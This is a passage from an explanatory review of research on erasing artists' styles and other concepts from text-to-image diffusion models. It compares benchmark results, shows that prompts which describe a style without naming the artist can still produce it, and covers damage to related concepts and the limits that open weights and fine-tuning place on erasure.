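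This is a simplification, because a real prompt has a separate list of numbers for each word or part of a word, but it shows the developer's difficulty. The closer the text encoder places a phrase to the artist's name, the more the edit affects it, even if the phrase is harmless. The developer can protect harmless phrases by adding them to the list to keep, and Zhang, Cheng and colleagues' method leaves the signal for everything on that list exactly as it was. But if the developer adds "swirling sky" and "thick paint" because many people use those words without thinking of Van Gogh, the edit can't stop anyone from combining them to imitate him.

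The choice of replacement matters too. In *SELECT*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five kinds of replacement for ten concepts. Replacements that overlapped with the original concept removed it least effectively, while unrelated ones removed it well but did the most damage to other concepts. The best compromise was a closely related concept without the original's defining features. For a painter's style, that could be another painter's style, so the developer might protect one artist by making the model imitate another.

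An art movement would be a less awkward replacement for an artist's style. *Erasing with Precision* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2025) gives the example of replacing Monet's style with impressionism. ChatGPT did much the same in 2023 when it replaced a barred artist's name with a movement, a medium and three adjectives.

Some recent methods leave the weights alone and change the prompt's numbers before they reach the image network. Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Semantic Surgery*. If *e* is the prompt, *c* the unwanted concept and *c*₀ an empty prompt, the corrected version is

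*e*′ = *e* − ρ(*c* − *c*₀)

Here ρ runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how strongly the prompt contains the concept. It depends on their similarity, so a description that isn't similar enough to the concept gets a ρ near 0 and hardly changes. The method is closer to a prompt classifier than to removal, although it corrects the request instead of refusing it.

### What a good erasure score means

Erasure looks close to solved on the usual tests. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) reports results from August for FLUX.1 Schnell, a fast version of Flux. After the researchers erased Van Gogh's style, a style classifier scored the results 0.00 on 50 prompts, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for four other methods. If these scores are shares of the pictures, the other methods each left two to four pictures in his style. Standard measures of picture quality and faithfulness to the prompt hardly changed.

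*Obliviate* (2026) extends erasure to generators that build a picture piece by piece instead of removing noise. It used 500 prompts written by a language model and scored how well the pictures matched "An image in the style of Vincent van Gogh", with a lower score meaning less of the style. The method had the lowest scores on two of the generators, 20.54 and 21.08, where some other methods left traces of van Gogh's swirling skies.

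Most of the prompts used to test style removal name the artist. The published examples in *Obliviate* end in phrases such as "blues of Van Gogh". *ActErase* (2026) combines the title of a painting with the artist's name. Xiong and colleagues erased 100 artists, kept another 100, and tested both groups with "Image in the style of" followed by a name. A good score on such prompts shows that the name no longer produces the style, which a blocklist also achieves.

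*FlowErase-OPD* also took its prompts from an older test set and doesn't give a style score for the unedited Flux model. In Frochte's test, Van Gogh's name already had little measurable effect on a related model, FLUX.1-dev. Some of the apparent success may therefore not be due to the erasure.

In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) asked whether erasure destroys what a model has learned or only steers the model away from it. They tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ten objects and three art styles. With ordinary prompts, a classifier recognised the erased concept in at most 4.4% of pictures. The researchers then searched for other inputs that would bring the concept back. For one method, UCE, these inputs raised the share from 4.4% to 71.2%.

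Three methods kept the share below 7% in the same search, but they damaged the rest of the model more. The classifier recognised unrelated concepts in 52% to 60% of their pictures, compared with 70% to 75% for the other four. A model treated with one of the three could still fill in the missing part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* recognisably. These figures average objects and styles together, and ordinary users don't run such searches. But the results show that a model can pass the usual test while most of what it learned remains in the weights.

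### Prompts that leave out the name

Fuchi and Takagi ran the most useful test of requests that describe a style without naming the artist. They applied 11 erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and removed 18 concepts one at a time, including the styles of Van Gogh, Monet, Hokusai and Greg Rutkowski. They tested each concept with prompts that named it and prompts that didn't. In one prompt that didn't name Van Gogh, they requested a lone oak reaching into a "swirling starry night of vibrant orange and yellow".

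For the prompts without names, the researchers had GPT-4o write descriptions and kept those that made the original model produce the concept. They wrote Rutkowski's by hand, perhaps because GPT-4o hadn't found a suitable description within its limit of five attempts. Other AI models then checked whether the edited generator still produced the concept. If it did, the score was zero. Otherwise, the score measured how much the new result had in common with the original, up to a maximum of 1.

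These are the average scores across the 11 methods, calculated from the published results:

| Erased concept | Prompt names it | Prompt only describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Artists' styles | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| Copyrighted characters and logos | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Celebrities | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Objects | 0.70 | 0.45 |

For styles, the methods scored between 0.93 and 0.98 when the prompt named the artist and between 0.18 and 0.58 when it only described the style. SDD scored highest on descriptions but also ruined the model's ability to draw other things. The next best, Receler, scored 0.42. It was specifically designed to withstand rewording, which suggests that better training can help.

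Styles did much worse than anything else in the last column, where all four rows use the same scale. The two columns use different scales because the test compares captions for the named prompts and images for the described ones. A score of 0.29 also doesn't mean that erasure worked 29% of the time, since a successful erasure scores below 1 whenever the picture changes in other ways.

The AI models that checked the pictures may have made style removal look less effective than it was. If a prompt asks for a swirling starry night, a generator from which Van Gogh's style had been fully removed could still draw one by following the description, and a checker might well label it as his style. The study also covers only four artists, with five pictures per prompt. It is still the best published evidence on this question, and it suggests that the 11 methods mostly broke the link between the artist's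 name and the style.

Two other studies tried prompts without names but showed the results only as pictures. *CASteer* (2025) tested whether a model would still draw Mickey Mouse for "A mouse from Disneyland" after he had been removed from it. *From Concept Erasure to Style Purification* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) used prompts that described Van Gogh's brushstrokes and colours without naming him. Deleting artists' names from the prompts didn't remove his style from these pictures, but the paper's own method, CAPE, visibly weakened it.

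CAPE looks for the style in the generator's picture features instead of in the words of the prompt. It compares three prompts, such as a castle by Van Gogh, a dog by Van Gogh and a castle by somebody else. The first two share mostly the style, while the first and third share mostly the castle. CAPE finds the features that fit the first pair but not the second, then reduces them as the picture forms. This is a promising way to deal with prompts that describe a style without naming the artist, because the features may be similar however the user asks for the style. But the researchers intend CAPE to act only when someone requests the protected style, so a company would still need to recognise the request.

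A stronger test would run the three-way comparison of plain, described and named prompts on the edited model. If erasure removed the style, the description would bring the picture no closer to the artist's work than the plain prompt did. If erasure only broke the link to the name, the description would work about as well as before.

### How a style is spread through the model

Styles may be harder to erase because more of the model contributes to them. Zhang, Zhang and Liu examined this in Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has 16 layers where the prompt influences the picture. They began with the original model and replaced one of these layers at a time with the same layer from an edited model. They then measured how much of the unwanted concept disappeared. If *pᵤ* is layer *u*'s share of the total effect, their measure of dispersion is

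*N* = 1 / (16 × Σ *pᵤ*²)

*N* is 1 if all the layers matter equally and 1/16 if a single layer does all the work. The researchers calculated it for more than 70 erased concepts of each kind:

| Concept | Average dispersion | Share of the effect from the most important layer | Share from the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artist's style | 0.702 | 20.9% | 65.8% |
| Object | 0.635 | 26.2% | 70.0% |
| Celebrity | 0.229 | 72.4% | 89.3% |

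Multiplying the dispersion by 16 gives a rough count of the layers that matter: about 11 for a style, 10 for an object and 4 for a celebrity. Celebrities are much less dispersed than the other two, but styles are only slightly more dispersed than objects, so dispersion alone can't explain why styles did so much worse in Fuchi and Takagi's test. The researchers used a face detector for celebrities and CLIP for the other two, which may account for part of the gap.

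*SELECT*, which has the same two lead authors, found a similar pattern with 100 concepts of each kind. It also found that erasure tended to be less complete for more dispersed concepts. This fits the idea that removing a style requires editing much of the model, and that each further edit may affect something else.

Removing a style may be harder in newer generators. Zhou and colleagues found that blanking the signals for the word "Snoopy" removed the cartoon dog from Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures. In Flux, which uses a different kind of text encoder, blanking a concept's own words didn't reliably remove it, because the encoder had spread the concept's meaning across the whole prompt. They solved this by averaging the signals from all the words.

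### Damage to other styles

The clearest measurements of how erasing one concept damages closely related ones come from tests on dog breeds. In *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026) erased one breed, the Chesapeake Bay retriever, and checked whether the model could still draw the others. Across nine earlier erasure methods, a classifier recognised the other breeds in 42% to 74% of pictures, but the method that scored 74% had mostly failed to remove the retriever.

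Erasing ten breeds together did far more damage. The classifier recognised the remaining breeds in only 1.5% of pictures after MACE and 10% after UCE. Shi and colleagues' own method kept this figure at 92%, but the ten breeds it was supposed to remove still appeared 27% of the time. A company that erased the styles of ten living fantasy painters might similarly damage the model's ability to produce fantasy art in general, or fail to remove some of the ten styles.

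Styles may behave differently from dog breeds, though. For each concept they erased, Zhang, Zhang and Liu chose eight closely related concepts, eight moderately related ones and eight distant ones. When they erased objects, 39% of the damage fell on the closely related group and 29% on the distant one. For styles, the figures were 35% and 33%, close to the third that each group would receive if distance made no difference. A developer who protects only the styles closest to Rutkowski's could therefore miss much of the damage.

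Some of that damage could affect the subjects an artist painted. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) checks whether a model can still draw stars after losing Van Gogh's style, using prompts such as "a tranquil depiction of stars". But in Fuchi and Takagi's test, a model that had supposedly lost the style still produced it when asked for "A painting of starry night". The developer has to remove Van Gogh's way of painting stars but keep the model's ability to draw them, even though the training captions may use the same words for both.

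### The case for removal and its limits

People who want to change the model can accept most of these results and argue that erasure methods are still new. A successful removal would reach further than any filter, because it would also work for misspelt names, descriptions and languages that the company's moderators don't read. It would remain in place if somebody downloaded the weights, and the company wouldn't need to check every prompt against a list of names.

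That last advantage is smaller than it sounds. When Shi and colleagues' method has several concepts to remove, it checks the wording and meaning of each prompt for them and activates only the relevant edits. Xiong and colleagues' method also estimates whether a prompt contains each concept. Both methods need a list of concepts while the generator is running. A permanent edit doesn't, but the developer still has to record which artists' styles it has erased, add artists who object later and repeat the work for every new model.

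Removing an artist's style takes little computing time. Shi and colleagues measured 530 seconds to remove ten concepts with their own method and 6,951 seconds with the slowest alternative, using one powerful graphics card. If the time grew in proportion, removing all 4,700 artists on Midjourney's list would take between 3 and 38 days on that card, which a large company could easily afford. Checking what each edit has done to everyone else's style would be a greater burden, and the results for ten dog breeds suggest that 4,700 edits could leave very little of the model intact.

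When a model's weights are open, its developer can't remove a style from the copies people have already downloaded. If Stability AI released a version without Rutkowski's style, anyone who wanted to imitate it could keep using the old one. Methods that correct prompts without changing the weights give even less protection, since someone running the model on their own computer can switch the correction off.

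Users can also teach the model the style again. Ren and colleagues' generator, which was trained only on photographs and had seen almost no art, learned to imitate painters from 9 to 50 works each. The task would probably be easier for a model that had lost one painter's style but retained thousands of others. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that restricting the training data may therefore not be enough to protect artists' styles. Artists can make fine-tuning harder by altering their pictures with a tool such as Shan and colleagues' Glaze before posting them, but this doesn't protect unaltered copies already online.

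Removing a style would last longest in a closed service such as ChatGPT, where users can't download the weights and OpenAI controls fine-tuning. Even there, a user can upload a painting and ask for another like it, so the model may be able to imitate the artist's style without having learned it beforehand.
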